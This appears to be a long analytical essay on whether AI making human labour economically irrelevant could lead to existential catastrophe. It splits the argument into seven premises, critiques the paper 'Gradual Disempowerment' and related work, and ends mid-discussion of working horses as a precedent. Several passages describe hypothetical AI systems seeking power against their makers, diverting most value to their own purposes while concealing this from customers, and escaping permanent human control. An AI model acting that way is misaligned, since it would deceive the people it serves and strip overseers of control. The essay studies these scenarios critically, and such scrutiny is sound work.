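# From human economic irrelevance to existential catastrophe: the premises in between

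## The argument and the premises it needs

Writers have described several ways artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to disaster for humanity. The best known involve deliberate misuse, such as engineered plagues, or machines that suddenly seize power. Another begins with the labour market. In its shortest form, the argument is: machines replace human work, so nobody needs humans any longer, so humans may perish. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, adds a middle step, arguing that people who lose economic leverage "also lose political and social influence". A flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) runs from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford what they need to survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the reasoning to possible human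 extinction.

The first step, assumed throughout, is that machines can do every job, including a soldier's and a judge's, better and more cheaply than any person. Whether that will ever happen is a separate dispute. The purpose of assuming it is to see how much of the rest of the argument follows from it.

Not much follows from human economic irrelevance by logic alone. A retired bus driver produces nothing that anyone sells, but she lives on a pension, on savings or with her children. To get from "nobody needs her work" to "she will die", one has to add the premise that nothing else keeps her alive.

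Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, found a similar gap in a related argument about AI systems that actively seize power. He separates power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing, as when a researcher cures cancer, grows rich and leaves her patients better off, but someone always loses when power-over is illegitimate. The simple inference from "AI gains power" to "humans lose power" mixes the two meanings, because the usual reasons for expecting AI to gain power concern power-to. Machines that outproduce people also gain power-to at first. Whether people lose as a result depends on other facts, such as whether the machines use up land and energy that people live on.

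### Terms

*Economic leverage* is the power a group has because others would lose output, revenue or service if it stopped working. Train drivers have it because a strike stops the trains. Once trains can run without drivers, a strike no longer stops them, and the drivers lose that leverage. They can still vote, sue, draw on savings or block the track, which working horses could not do when engines replaced them.

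Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people keep or improve their living standards while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure basic needs or basic freedoms. Either loss is enough, so absolute disempowerment does not by itself imply starvation and can include a well-fed population under total surveillance.

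*Existential catastrophe* can mean human extinction or, more broadly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The broader definition comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) lists three kinds of existential catastrophe: a world without humans, a world where civilisation has permanently collapsed, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives but in a form with little or no value. Under this definition, many people could still be alive after an existential catastrophe.

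How one measures "potential" matters especially for this argument. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the rival definitions, among them loss of potential and loss of expected value. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, identifies a problem with each. If humanity's potential is the best future still open to it, then a world under permanent machine rule may have lost nothing, because the machines could choose to hand power back, however unlikely that is. If an existential catastrophe is instead a steep fall in the expected value of the future, machine rule can count as one despite the small chance of a handover, but so could mere bad news, such as learning that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought. Carlsmith leaves the matter open and works with a loose definition, which is precise enough for what follows: an event that drastically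 reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take.

### Two routes and seven premises

The argument can end in two ways, one for each sense of catastrophe. On the *causal route*, lost leverage leads to deprivation and then to mass death or extinction. On the *loss-of-control route*, the permanent loss of human control is itself the catastrophe, even if people live well. The table splits the routes into premises. This split is a reconstruction, and none of these authors sets out the argument in quite this way.

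| Premise | Claim | What would make it false | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | States and firms treat people well mainly because they need their work, taxes or military service. | Governments that get almost nothing from their people's work keep up schools, clinics and courts for generations. | Causal |
| Income | People who lose their wages will not get enough from assets or transfers. | A tax on automated firms pays every adult enough for food, rent and medicine. | Causal |
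| Safeguard | Votes, law, social norms and altruism fail to protect people whom nobody needs. | Jobless majorities go on winning elections, and the winners go on obeying the courts. | Causal |
| Subsistence | The losses go below what people need to live, and do not stop at a smaller share. | People's share of output shrinks to a sliver, but the sliver buys more than their wages did. | Causal |
| Universality | The losses reach all humans, including those who rule or own the machines. | A president or a few hundred shareholders can still order the machines to stop, and they stop. | Both |
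| Permanence | Nobody can later reverse the losses. | The grandchildren of those who gave up control vote to take it back, and succeed. | Loss of control |
| Value | A future that humans do not control is worth far less than one they do. | The systems in charge care about people's welfare and govern better than people did. | Loss of control |

The dependence and safeguard premises are easy to confuse. The dependence premise concerns why people are treated decently now. One place to test it is the *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from resources such as oil and little from taxing its people. The safeguard premise concerns what protections remain once people are no longer needed. The argument requires both premises because a right that a government first granted out of need may be hard to withdraw after the need has passed.

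Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says that every feedback loop makes matters worse in the two scenarios he studies, one of which comes from Kulveit and colleagues. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest and expect automated policing to stop it early. The objection still matters because people who face ruin usually resist, and a defender of the safeguard premise has to explain why they would lose.

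If the economy grew large enough, people could lose almost all of their share of income and still have enough to live on. After a hundredfold rise in output, one per cent of it would equal everything the world produces now. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a machine economy might be hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's. He doubted that people who produce nothing would keep their property rights in it, but he granted that keeping humans alive would be very cheap and that the outcome was not a foregone conclusion. For the subsistence premise to hold in such an economy, either people must get virtually none of the output or necessities must become scarce. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests the latter, with machines bidding up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

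Even after mass starvation, the causal route to extinction would still need the universality premise, that the harm reaches everyone. The owner of an automated farm would still have food after wages disappeared. If most people lose power and a small human group gains it, the outcome is *power concentration*, which could be monstrous and kill billions but would leave survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, emphasize this gap. People live scattered across the globe in very different circumstances, so a process that wrecks the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to reach everyone who is left.

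If the argument reaches extinction, it needs no permanence premise, because extinction is permanent. It may still need a kind of value premise. Ord uses "humanity" to include new kinds of moral agents that humans might give rise to, so anyone who regards the machines as worthy heirs can accept that *Homo sapiens* dies out and deny that humanity's potential is lost. Sienicki and Sienicki class extinction as existential by assuming that no such successor preserves what mattered.

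The loss-of-control route does not require people to go hungry, but it relies more on other premises. The universality premise now has to cover control as well as welfare, so that no human, even in government or on a company board, can still steer. The argument also now needs separate evidence that the loss is permanent, including an explanation of what prevents people from regaining control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to take them back, and that failing to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible.

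Even people who take the other premises seriously disagree about the value premise. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to aligned AI, roughly AI that does what people want of it, could be a very good outcome, since humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts that a future without human control need not mean doom, but he thinks a good one would be extremely hard to arrange, and least likely if humans lost control unintentionally. Carlsmith similarly writes that sharing power with AI systems may in the end be right, but that people should choose it knowingly. He rejects the hope that clever systems will converge on good goals simply because those goals are right.

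Bales describes a difficult case in which humans keep most of the Earth and flourish there, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way and decide everything that happens in it. Humanity would have lost its say over nearly all of civilisation, but nobody on Earth would be worse off. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment. Part of the disagreement is about what the AI systems would care about, which is a factual question. The other part is about whether self-government has value apart from its results, which forecasts can't settle.

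### Multiplying the premises

A chain of likely steps can have an unlikely end. Take the five premises of the causal route and suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a probability of 0.9 once the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is

P(all five) = P(dependence) × P(income, given dependence) × … × P(universality, given the other four) = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

If each step has a probability of 0.8, the probability that all of them hold is about 0.33. At 0.5 each, it is about 0.03. Someone who finds each premise fairly convincing, at 0.8, should therefore still think there is about a 0.67 probability that at least one fails. All of these figures are conditional on full replacement of human work, so they are not forecasts of catastrophe.

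The words "given the earlier ones" can make a large difference to the result. Suppose that one hidden fact, such as how ruthlessly states compete, affects all five premises. There is an even chance that competition is fierce, in which case each premise has a probability of 0.9. Otherwise it is mild, and each has a probability of 0.1. Each premise then has an overall probability of 0.5, and multiplying the five gives 0.03. The true figure is about 0.30, ten times as much, because the premises tend to be true together when competition is fierce. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the correct figure. The first premise starts at 0.5, but if it holds, competition is probably fierce, so the second rises to 0.82 and the later ones to about 0.9.

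People find this hard to do in their heads. Carlsmith built an argument of the same form about a different danger, AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. It had six premises, each with a probability given the ones before, and the product came to about 5 per cent for a catastrophe by 2070. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10. He lists three ways in which such a calculation can mislead:

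- People fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises had turned out true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are.
- People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise drags the product down. If one cuts each of the five causal premises in two and gives every half 0.9, the result drops from 0.59 to 0.35, though nobody has learned anything.
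- The conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false.

He adds that the fix is also risky, because an argument with only one or two premises can leave unstated some steps that really do all have to hold.

The last item on his list is about other paths to the same end. Sienicki and Sienicki calculate the total probability of catastrophe by adding the probability that it comes by the path under study to the probability that it comes some other way. If the causal chain has a probability of 0.33, and existential catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance when the chain breaks, the total is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.1, or about 0.40. The chain's probability is thus a lower bound on the probability of existential catastrophe as a whole. Some other paths, such as an engineered plague, would raise the total without supporting the argument from lost work. The loss-of-control route would support it,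 but both routes need the universality premise, so both fail if a handful of people keep command of the machines.

Adding probabilities can also mislead. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, the forum writer TFD describes the opposite error, in which someone lists many paths to disaster, rates the probability of each a little too high, and adds them up. Ten mutually exclusive paths at 0.05 each give a total probability of 0.5. If the right figure for each was 0.01, the total is 0.1.

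## The Gradual Disempowerment paper: from lost influence to possible extinction

The seven premises are a reconstruction, so this section checks how many of them appear in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025. They ask what could go wrong if AI improves step by step and never revolts. They look at the economy, culture and the state, and call each "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. An aligned system can still be unjust, because people sometimes want unjust things, but the paper sets questions of justice aside.

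### The six claims

The argument has six steps. In simpler words than the original, they are:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
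3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward behaviour that harms people. AI may be better than people at earning those rewards, and so do more harm.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in another worse. A company with enough money, for example, can influence the laws that regulate it.
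6. If the systems drift far enough, and do so together, people can no longer command resources or influence events. In the end they may be unable even to feed and protect themselves. An outcome like that would be an existential catastrophe.

"Gradual Disempowerment" illustrates the second claim with coffee. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup whenever she likes because farmers, shippers and baristas all want to earn a living. None of them needs to care about her, and she can pay because she has work too. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the American economy and that about 60 per cent of output goes to labour. If machines do the work, she loses her wages, and coffee businesses no longer have a reason to serve her.

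The first five claims are about influence. The sixth also starts with influence but moves to survival in one sentence: "With sufficient disempowerment, even basic self-preservation and sustenance may become unfeasible." This is hard to deny because of the word "sufficient". People who lose enough control over food will go hungry, but the sentence gives no reason to expect the loss to go that far.

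The last sentence of the claim is also ambiguous. The "outcome" that would be an existential catastrophe could be the hunger, as on the causal route, or the loss of influence, as on the loss-of-control route. The abstract supports the second reading, because in it the catastrophe comes about "through the permanent disempowerment of humanity", with no mention of deaths.

### Relative and absolute loss

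For each of the three systems, the authors describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, and a worse one, absolute disempowerment.

In the milder economic outcome, labour's share of output falls towards zero, but people live well on investments, government payments or a universal basic income. Markets increasingly serve machines, and in the end almost all economic activity might consist of building computers and running calculations that mean nothing to any human. Kulveit and colleagues accept that living standards might not fall, but they still call this outcome "an enormous loss of human potential" because people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards their own ends.

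In the worse outcome, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives three mechanisms for this. The first is the bidding war for land, energy and raw materials. The second is neglect: as people's share of spending shrinks, firms stop making resource-hungry goods for them and let the supply chains decay. Anything that mainly needs cheap machine thinking might stay plentiful, so a person could have endless virtual entertainment but be unable to afford bread. The third is exclusion from decisions. Financial markets might move too fast for people to take part, and the economy might become too complex for them to understand or regulate. They could end up living like cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed" by a system they cannot comprehend.

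Only the bidding war and the neglect threaten anyone's food supply. Exclusion from decisions is evidence for lost control, but it doesn't support the subsistence premise, because the cattle in the comparison are excluded too and still eat every day. The comparison also fits people without economic use poorly, since a farmer feeds cattle because he can sell them.

Economic growth could offset the neglect. If human spending fell from 70 per cent of the economy to 1 per cent while the economy grew a hundredfold, people would spend about 40 per cent more than they do now, and bakers rarely abandon a market that has grown that much. Neglect becomes a serious threat only if growth is much weaker, people's share falls much further, or bread becomes far more expensive to make.

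This last possibility leads back to the bidding war. If *s* is the human share of spending, *G* the growth of the economy and *k* the rise in the price of necessities relative to other goods, the quantity of necessities that people could afford changes by a factor of

(*s* / 0.7) × *G* / *k*.

If *s* is 0.01, *G* is 100 and the relative price of necessities rises tenfold, people who spent everything on necessities could buy about a seventh of what they could buy that way today. Without the price rise, they could buy 1.4 times as much as today. These are averages, so many people could starve even if the average were comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues give no figures for *s*, *G* or the price rise, though the subsistence premise depends on all three.

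In the milder outcome for culture, humans would be in a position like that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and languages may thrive while they remain marginal in the states around them. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes this result as "not obviously bad in and of itself", though it would leave people less able to steer how culture develops.

The worse cultural outcome comes close to explaining how mass death could happen. Until now, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. An ideology that machines spread and maintain could outlive its human victims. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson considers this one of the paper's best points. He doubts it would decide the outcome, because people have strong instincts against dying and, if they still had money, would keep choosing which culture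 to pay for.

A state that runs on AI might at first look like an improvement, with less crime, less petty corruption and more tax revenue. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones. In the worse outcome, the state serves only its own survival, people can no longer understand the law, and officials treat human judgement as a security risk. People would lose their autonomy and dignity, but nothing in this account implies that they would go without food.

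### Which premises the paper supports

| Premise | What the authors offer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | States extended schooling and political rights when they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. States that live on oil need their citizens less. | Argued |
| Income | Wages disappear, and replacing them would take "unprecedented" redistribution. The milder outcome allows for this. | Argued in part |
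| Safeguard | Automated police stop unrest early, the law grows too complex to use, and trouble spreads between systems. | Argued |
| Subsistence | Necessities become unaffordable or unavailable, by an unspecified amount. | Sketched |
| Universality | The loss is "global", and even politicians no longer make the real decisions. | Asserted for control, absent for survival |
| Permanence | Automated security forces rule out revolution, and competitors displace anyone who holds back. | Argued for a long period, asserted for all time |
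| Value | Even a comfortable loss of economic control wastes human potential. | Asserted, with a one-line reason |

The paper gives the most evidence for the dependence premise and the least for the universality premise. Davidson objects that it never explains how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power too. He guesses that everyone losing power while AI does what people want is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what people want.

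The paper's only direct argument for extinction is in its executive summary. Kulveit and colleagues write there that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction "or similar outcomes" because it would be global and permanent, and because human flourishing needs "substantial resources in global terms". The first reason simply states the universality and permanence premises. The second is about flourishing, which takes far more resources than survival. A family can survive without a car, a hospital or a heated house. Humanity would go extinct only if nobody anywhere had enough to survive.

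The phrase about resources is more plausible for land than for money. Even if food became very cheap relative to total output, growing it would still take up a lot of land if people kept farming as they do now. A defender could build an argument on this difference, but "Gradual Disempowerment" does not develop it, and the phrase does not reappear in the main text.

Elsewhere, the paper mentions extinction only in its survey of other people's work, which quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He named pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible causes, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050 in most of these cases. Those causes could in principle reach everyone, including the owner of an automated farm. Kulveit and colleagues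 neither endorse the forecast nor explain how pollution or war would kill the last survivors.

### How the three systems affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between systems can do harm as well as good. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, so people might hope that a healthy system would correct an unhealthy one. But for decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

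"Gradual Disempowerment" adds that a repair in one place can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they now depend on the government. People used to have leverage over the government because it needed their taxes, but now it has leverage over them. The paper also argues that the same temptation to bring in AI exists in all three systems, because companies want cheaper work, states want an advantage over rival states, and individuals want patient companions.

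Davidson asks why the three systems, which start out good for people, would not keep one another good. A small model, which is not in the paper, shows what an answer would need. Suppose that AI directly reduces human influence in each system by *d* points, and that each system also suffers a fraction *c* of the average loss in the other two. The total loss *L* in each system is then

*L* = *d* + *cL*, so *L* = *d* / (1 − *c*).

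If *d* is 10 and *c* is 0.5, each system loses 20 points, twice the direct loss. If the systems resist one another's decline, *c* is negative, and a *c* of −0.5 reduces the loss to about 6.7 points. Positive feedback between systems enlarges gains as well as losses. If AI directly increases human influence by 10 points, for instance by giving everyone an excellent lawyer, a *c* of 0.5 doubles the gain to 20.

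The result therefore depends on the direct effect and on whether it hits all three systems. If only the economy takes a direct loss of 10 points and *c* is 0.5, the economy ends up 12 points down and the other two only 4 each. The tobacco example shows only that losses can spread, so the best answer to Davidson in *Gradual Disempowerment* is its point about common temptation, which gives a reason to expect direct losses in all three systems.

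Davidson read the paper as describing a sequence that starts in the economy, where people lose economic power first and then cultural influence and control of the state. He thinks people would keep economic power through what they own, and so would keep the other two. A co-author replied that the most worrying version starts in culture, when the idea that people should hand AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible, wins the public debate. Davidson accepted that ordinary competition between firms could spread such an idea even while people stayed rich. He then said the paper's argument was really about competitive pressure to hand decisions to misaligned AI.

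This exchange complicates the argument that lost work leads to catastrophe. If the path to catastrophe can start with a change in ideas while people still have money, human economic irrelevance isn't the only cause and may not be necessary. Lost work could still make matters worse, because people who depend on government payments are in a weak position to resist.

### Is the argument a motte-and-bailey?

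*Gradual Disempowerment* argues at length for lost influence and only briefly for extinction, so a suspicious reader might accuse it of a motte-and-bailey. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named this kind of doctrine after a type of medieval castle. People wanted to live in the bailey, which was pleasant but poorly defended. When attackers came, they retreated to the motte, a dark, damp stone tower on a mound, and they moved back out when the attackers gave up. In a motte-and-bailey doctrine, the bailey is an exciting claim that supporters want to hold, and the motte is a dull one that they defend under criticism.

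One of Shackel's examples is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who made dramatic statements about truth and power but defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing statements. Under this definition, the dramatic statements become ordinary remarks about institutions. Shackel identifies such a doctrine by its "systematic vacillation" between the two positions.

He later clarified that the term describes a body of claims, which is not itself a fallacy. The fallacy occurs when someone presents the argument for the dull claim as if it proved the exciting one. Two people can also commit it together, with one announcing the exciting claim and the other defending the dull one, so the fact that neither made both claims is no excuse.

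An honest argument can also have a weak and a strong version. A doctor may say that a drug lowers blood pressure and might also prevent strokes. She misleads nobody if she gives separate evidence for each claim and drops the second if its evidence fails. But it would be a motte-and-bailey to advertise the drug as a cure for strokes, answer every critic with blood-pressure readings, and then go back to calling it a cure.

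No published critic appears to have made this charge against *Gradual Disempowerment* in these words, but a critic could begin with the title. The original subtitle refers to "Systemic Existential Risks". *Position*, the version Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July, has a more direct title, "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment". Many readers will take "existential risk" to mean that everyone might die. The executive summary of the January version encourages this reading, but most of the main text is about people losing influence over systems that may continue to feed them.

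The critic could also cite an online discussion in which a co-author described the paper as largely arguing that long technological unemployment, without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation, would leave civilisation serving people's interests worse and worse. Someone could accept all of this and still expect humanity to survive comfortably. If this summary is fair, the argument supports a much weaker conclusion than extinction.

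In their defence, Kulveit and colleagues keep the two versions apart, describing relative and absolute loss under separate headings in all three parts of the paper. They also say explicitly that even the comfortable economic version would waste humanity's potential, citing Ord, whose definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. In the ICML abstract, the catastrophe is likewise permanent disempowerment, and extinction is not mentioned. In the January version, they write that extinction "could plausibly" happen, which is a weak hedge.

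"Gradual Disempowerment" would probably achieve its purpose if everyone accepted only the modest claim, because its recommendations make sense even if nobody starves. It recommends that researchers track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, that governments require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue, and that institutions make democracy faster and more representative. The prospect of extinction would make these proposals more urgent, and might persuade a government to accept sacrifices it would otherwise refuse.

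A commenter under Davidson's post also defended the bold claim openly rather than retreating to the modest one. Davidson had suggested separating "everyone dying" from a future that was merely much worse than it could have been. The commenter granted that states or very rich people could easily afford to keep humanity alive, but predicted that some of them would prefer a replacement, such as a simulation of humanity's finest moments. This is speculative, and Davidson answered that keeping everyone alive would be extremely cheap.

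On this evidence, the motte-and-bailey charge fails. The paper makes a strong claim with too little support, which is a more ordinary fault. The charge also fails because a motte has to be easy to defend, and the claim that a comfortable loss of control would be an existential catastrophe is itself disputed.

A defender could use each disputed claim to protect the other. If a critic says that people would still have enough to eat, the defender can answer that losing control is catastrophic anyway. If another critic says that a good life under good machines is no catastrophe, the defender can answer that people might starve. Either reply is legitimate once, but someone who has lost both arguments can't defend the conclusion by alternating between them.

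### Would losing control be a catastrophe?

If people do not starve, the conclusion depends on the value premise, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss only briefly. They argue that people would lose the ability to direct resources towards ends they chose themselves. But if machines directed resources towards those same ends more competently, it is unclear how much people would have lost.

Davidson challenges the paper on roughly this point. He compares human leaders in a world of aligned superhuman AI to a ten-year-old making major decisions, and thinks that refusing to hand decisions over to AI could be a grave mistake. Handing them over might even increase people's control in one sense, because more of what they wanted would happen.

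A co-author answered by asking whom the government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the American state as an institution, officials would rubber-stamp its decisions and no human would have real power. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight this. Davidson asked why, in the first case, officials would not foresee their loss of power and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

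Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. The co-author had in mind AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between different wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He maintained that gradual disempowerment could happen with AI like this. He conceded that it could not happen if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after ideal reflection. He worried that people would get something much less than ideal, which is a prediction about technology and institutions. He did not defend the view that rule by ideal machines would be a disaster. Davidson replied that even with AI aligned only in the first sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

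Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument. In his story, anyone who wants to stay competitive has to use AI systems that give their owners a little of the value they produce and divert more than 99 per cent to purposes of their own. People adopt ideologies that excuse this, and AI companies stop offering systems that tell customers the truth about it. Nobody has to die, but humanity wastes almost everything it could have done with the resources of space. Davidson found this story coherent but unlikely. He found a version in which everyone dies harder to believe, because people would have a much stronger reason to coordinate. Even a sympathetic version of the argument therefore reaches existential catastrophe more easily through the value premise than through starvation.

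Another objection comes from impartial ethics, which gives no special weight to one's own group. One reader of the paper argued that peaceful disempowerment could be good. European aristocrats lost much of their relative power during the industrial revolution, yet many of them stayed comfortable, and most other people became better off. AI systems might also have interests that matter morally, in which case a flourishing machine civilisation could be worth having even if humans played a small part in it. Humans could want this for AI systems in the way that parents want their children to grow up and pursue their own goals.

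This objection makes two claims. The first is that a group can lose power without falling into poverty, as the aristocrats did, which bears on the subsistence premise. The aristocrats are weak evidence, because the people who overtook them were human and had the same bodily needs. Another reader doubted that human law could bind superhuman machines, and asked whether chimpanzees could have used legal means to protect their forests from people. The second claim, about machine interests, challenges the value premise, but it holds only if the machines have experiences or interests that matter morally. If the economy consisted of unconscious machines, an impartial observer would have nothing to weigh against what humans had lost.

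Bales describes more exactly what people might lose, although he deliberately leaves open whether every loss would be bad. In his terms, *domination* means that AI holds illegitimate power over people, *incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to get food and shelter or build meaningful lives, and *disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Incapacitation would be terrible on almost any view. The value premise is needed mainly for disenfranchisement, where people may be safe and prosperous but no longer decide what happens.

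Bales sees one link from disenfranchisement to extinction. People who care whether humanity survives now make many important decisions, and replacing them with machines that don't care would remove this protection. That would raise the risk of extinction without making it the expected result, and machines that did care about human survival would not raise the risk in this way.

He also describes a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this and benefit from it, so the coach has power over them without disempowering them. Davidson hopes for something similar from aligned AI. But a team can leave a bad coach, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is "effectively irreversible". A generation that irreversibly handed over control would also be deciding for its descendants, who never agreed to it.

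## Working horses after the engine

Working horses are a well-known precedent for the causal route. In 1900, Americans kept more than 20 million horses and mules. By 1960, engines did nearly all of their work, and most of the animals were gone. In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) sums up the popular argument that horses became obsolete once tractors could do what they did, and that AI can now do what people do. Horses are a useful test case because the argument's first step, that nobody needs a group's work any more, did happen to them.

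### What writers have made of the comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief, who later won a Nobel prize, had drawn the comparison by 1966. He expected computers to replace mental work as engines had replaced muscle. In 1982 he wrote that there were reasons to believe human labour would not remain the main factor of production (reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2016). But he did not think people were doomed. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he pointed out that people can reason and vote, and he proposed a shorter working week and payments to keep up family incomes. In a 1983 chapter (reposted on the blog Fabius Maximus, 2015), he joked that Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget.

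His warning seemed to be coming true when American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982. Since then, as *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes, unemployment has mostly stayed far below that level, and median real wages have not fallen.

In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark observes that the Industrial Revolution eventually raised the wages of even unskilled people, while horses largely lost their work. He explains that there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

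In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee took the comparison seriously but thought Leontief had missed some important differences. In extracts published in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2015), they argue that people often want to deal with another person, and that people can own capital and vote for policies that protect them. They also warn that the ownership of capital is very uneven. Another difference they give is that "humans can revolt," a point Brynjolfsson (2017) repeated in a set of slides.

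Jones's *Horses*, a five-minute talk published in December 2025, is about how quickly machines can replace workers. Engines improved steadily for two centuries before they suddenly matched horses. Jones was one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, where he and other long-serving staff used to answer about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Within six months of Anthropic's model Claude becoming good enough to help, 80 per cent of the questions he used to get had disappeared. He hopes people will get the two decades that horses had, but expects them to get much less.

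None of these writers argues that the end of human work would kill people. Anyone who uses the horse analogy to support the causal route has to add that claim, so it matters how the horses disappeared.

### How the herd shrank

Horses kept their work through several earlier inventions that seemed likely to replace them. A horse can pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, yet canals did not reduce the number of horses, because people sent far more goods. The railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the daily coaches on that route from 29 to one in about three years. But passengers and freight still had to reach the station, and the number of British horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In 1900, someone could have cited a long series of false alarms to argue that horses would keep their work, much as optimists about human work do now.

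The number of working horses fell after the internal combustion engine arrived. In England, according to Clark, it peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and was below two million by 1924. In the United States, the number of horses and mules had grown sixfold between 1840 and 1900. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the American horse population was 70 per cent below its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent below it by 1960, when about three million horses remained. Riding for pleasure later led to a partial recovery.

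Jones describes a steeper decline, in which 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The two accounts can't both be right. If the herd in 1950 was 30 per cent of its peak size but only 10 per cent of its 1930 size, the 1930 herd would have been three times as large as the peak. The slower decline fits better with what farmers owned. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 per cent had a tractor and no work animals.

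Most of the horses that disappeared in the early decades did not go to slaughter. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, whom the same essay quotes, found that 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940 and that federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000, or 6 per cent of them. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying machines, partly out of attachment. The share that went to slaughter rose in the late 1940s and early 1950s but never reached half. These figures exclude any slaughter outside inspected plants, so the true share was probably somewhat higher.

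The rest of the decline must have come mainly from owners breeding fewer animals. In a herd of 100 horses that each live 20 years, five old horses die each year and five foals replace them. If the owners cut breeding to 1.5 foals a year, after 20 years only the 30 horses born since then will remain, a 70 per cent decline without anyone killing a healthy animal.

The horse is therefore a weaker precedent for mass death than it appears from the population figures. The closest human parallel would be a long fall in births. But owners decided whether a mare would have a foal, whereas people mostly decide for themselves whether to have children. That would change if a government or a machine took control of human reproduction, but losing a job does not give anyone else that control.

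### Earnings and upkeep

A farmer who cares only about money keeps a working horse as long as it earns more than it costs to keep. Alfred Marshall took this for granted in *Principles of Economics*, a standard textbook from 1890, remarking that a breed of horses that didn't earn its keep would disappear.

Many economists think *comparative advantage* protects people from what happened to horses. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each specialises in the work for which it gives up the least other output. In 2015 Joel Mokyr and two co-authors argued on this basis that most workers would still have useful tasks in a highly automated economy. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) replied by applying the argument to horses. Horses are still strong and clever, and they too must have had a comparative advantage in something,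 but demand for their labour collapsed.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why with an example. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Each acre the tractor ploughs means hauling ten fewer ton-miles, but each acre the horse ploughs means hauling only five fewer, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

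Suppose the farmer has three acres to plough each day and hires out any spare capacity for haulage. With the tractor alone, he spends three-fifths of the day ploughing and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has time to haul 30. The horse is therefore worth 10 ton-miles a day to him.

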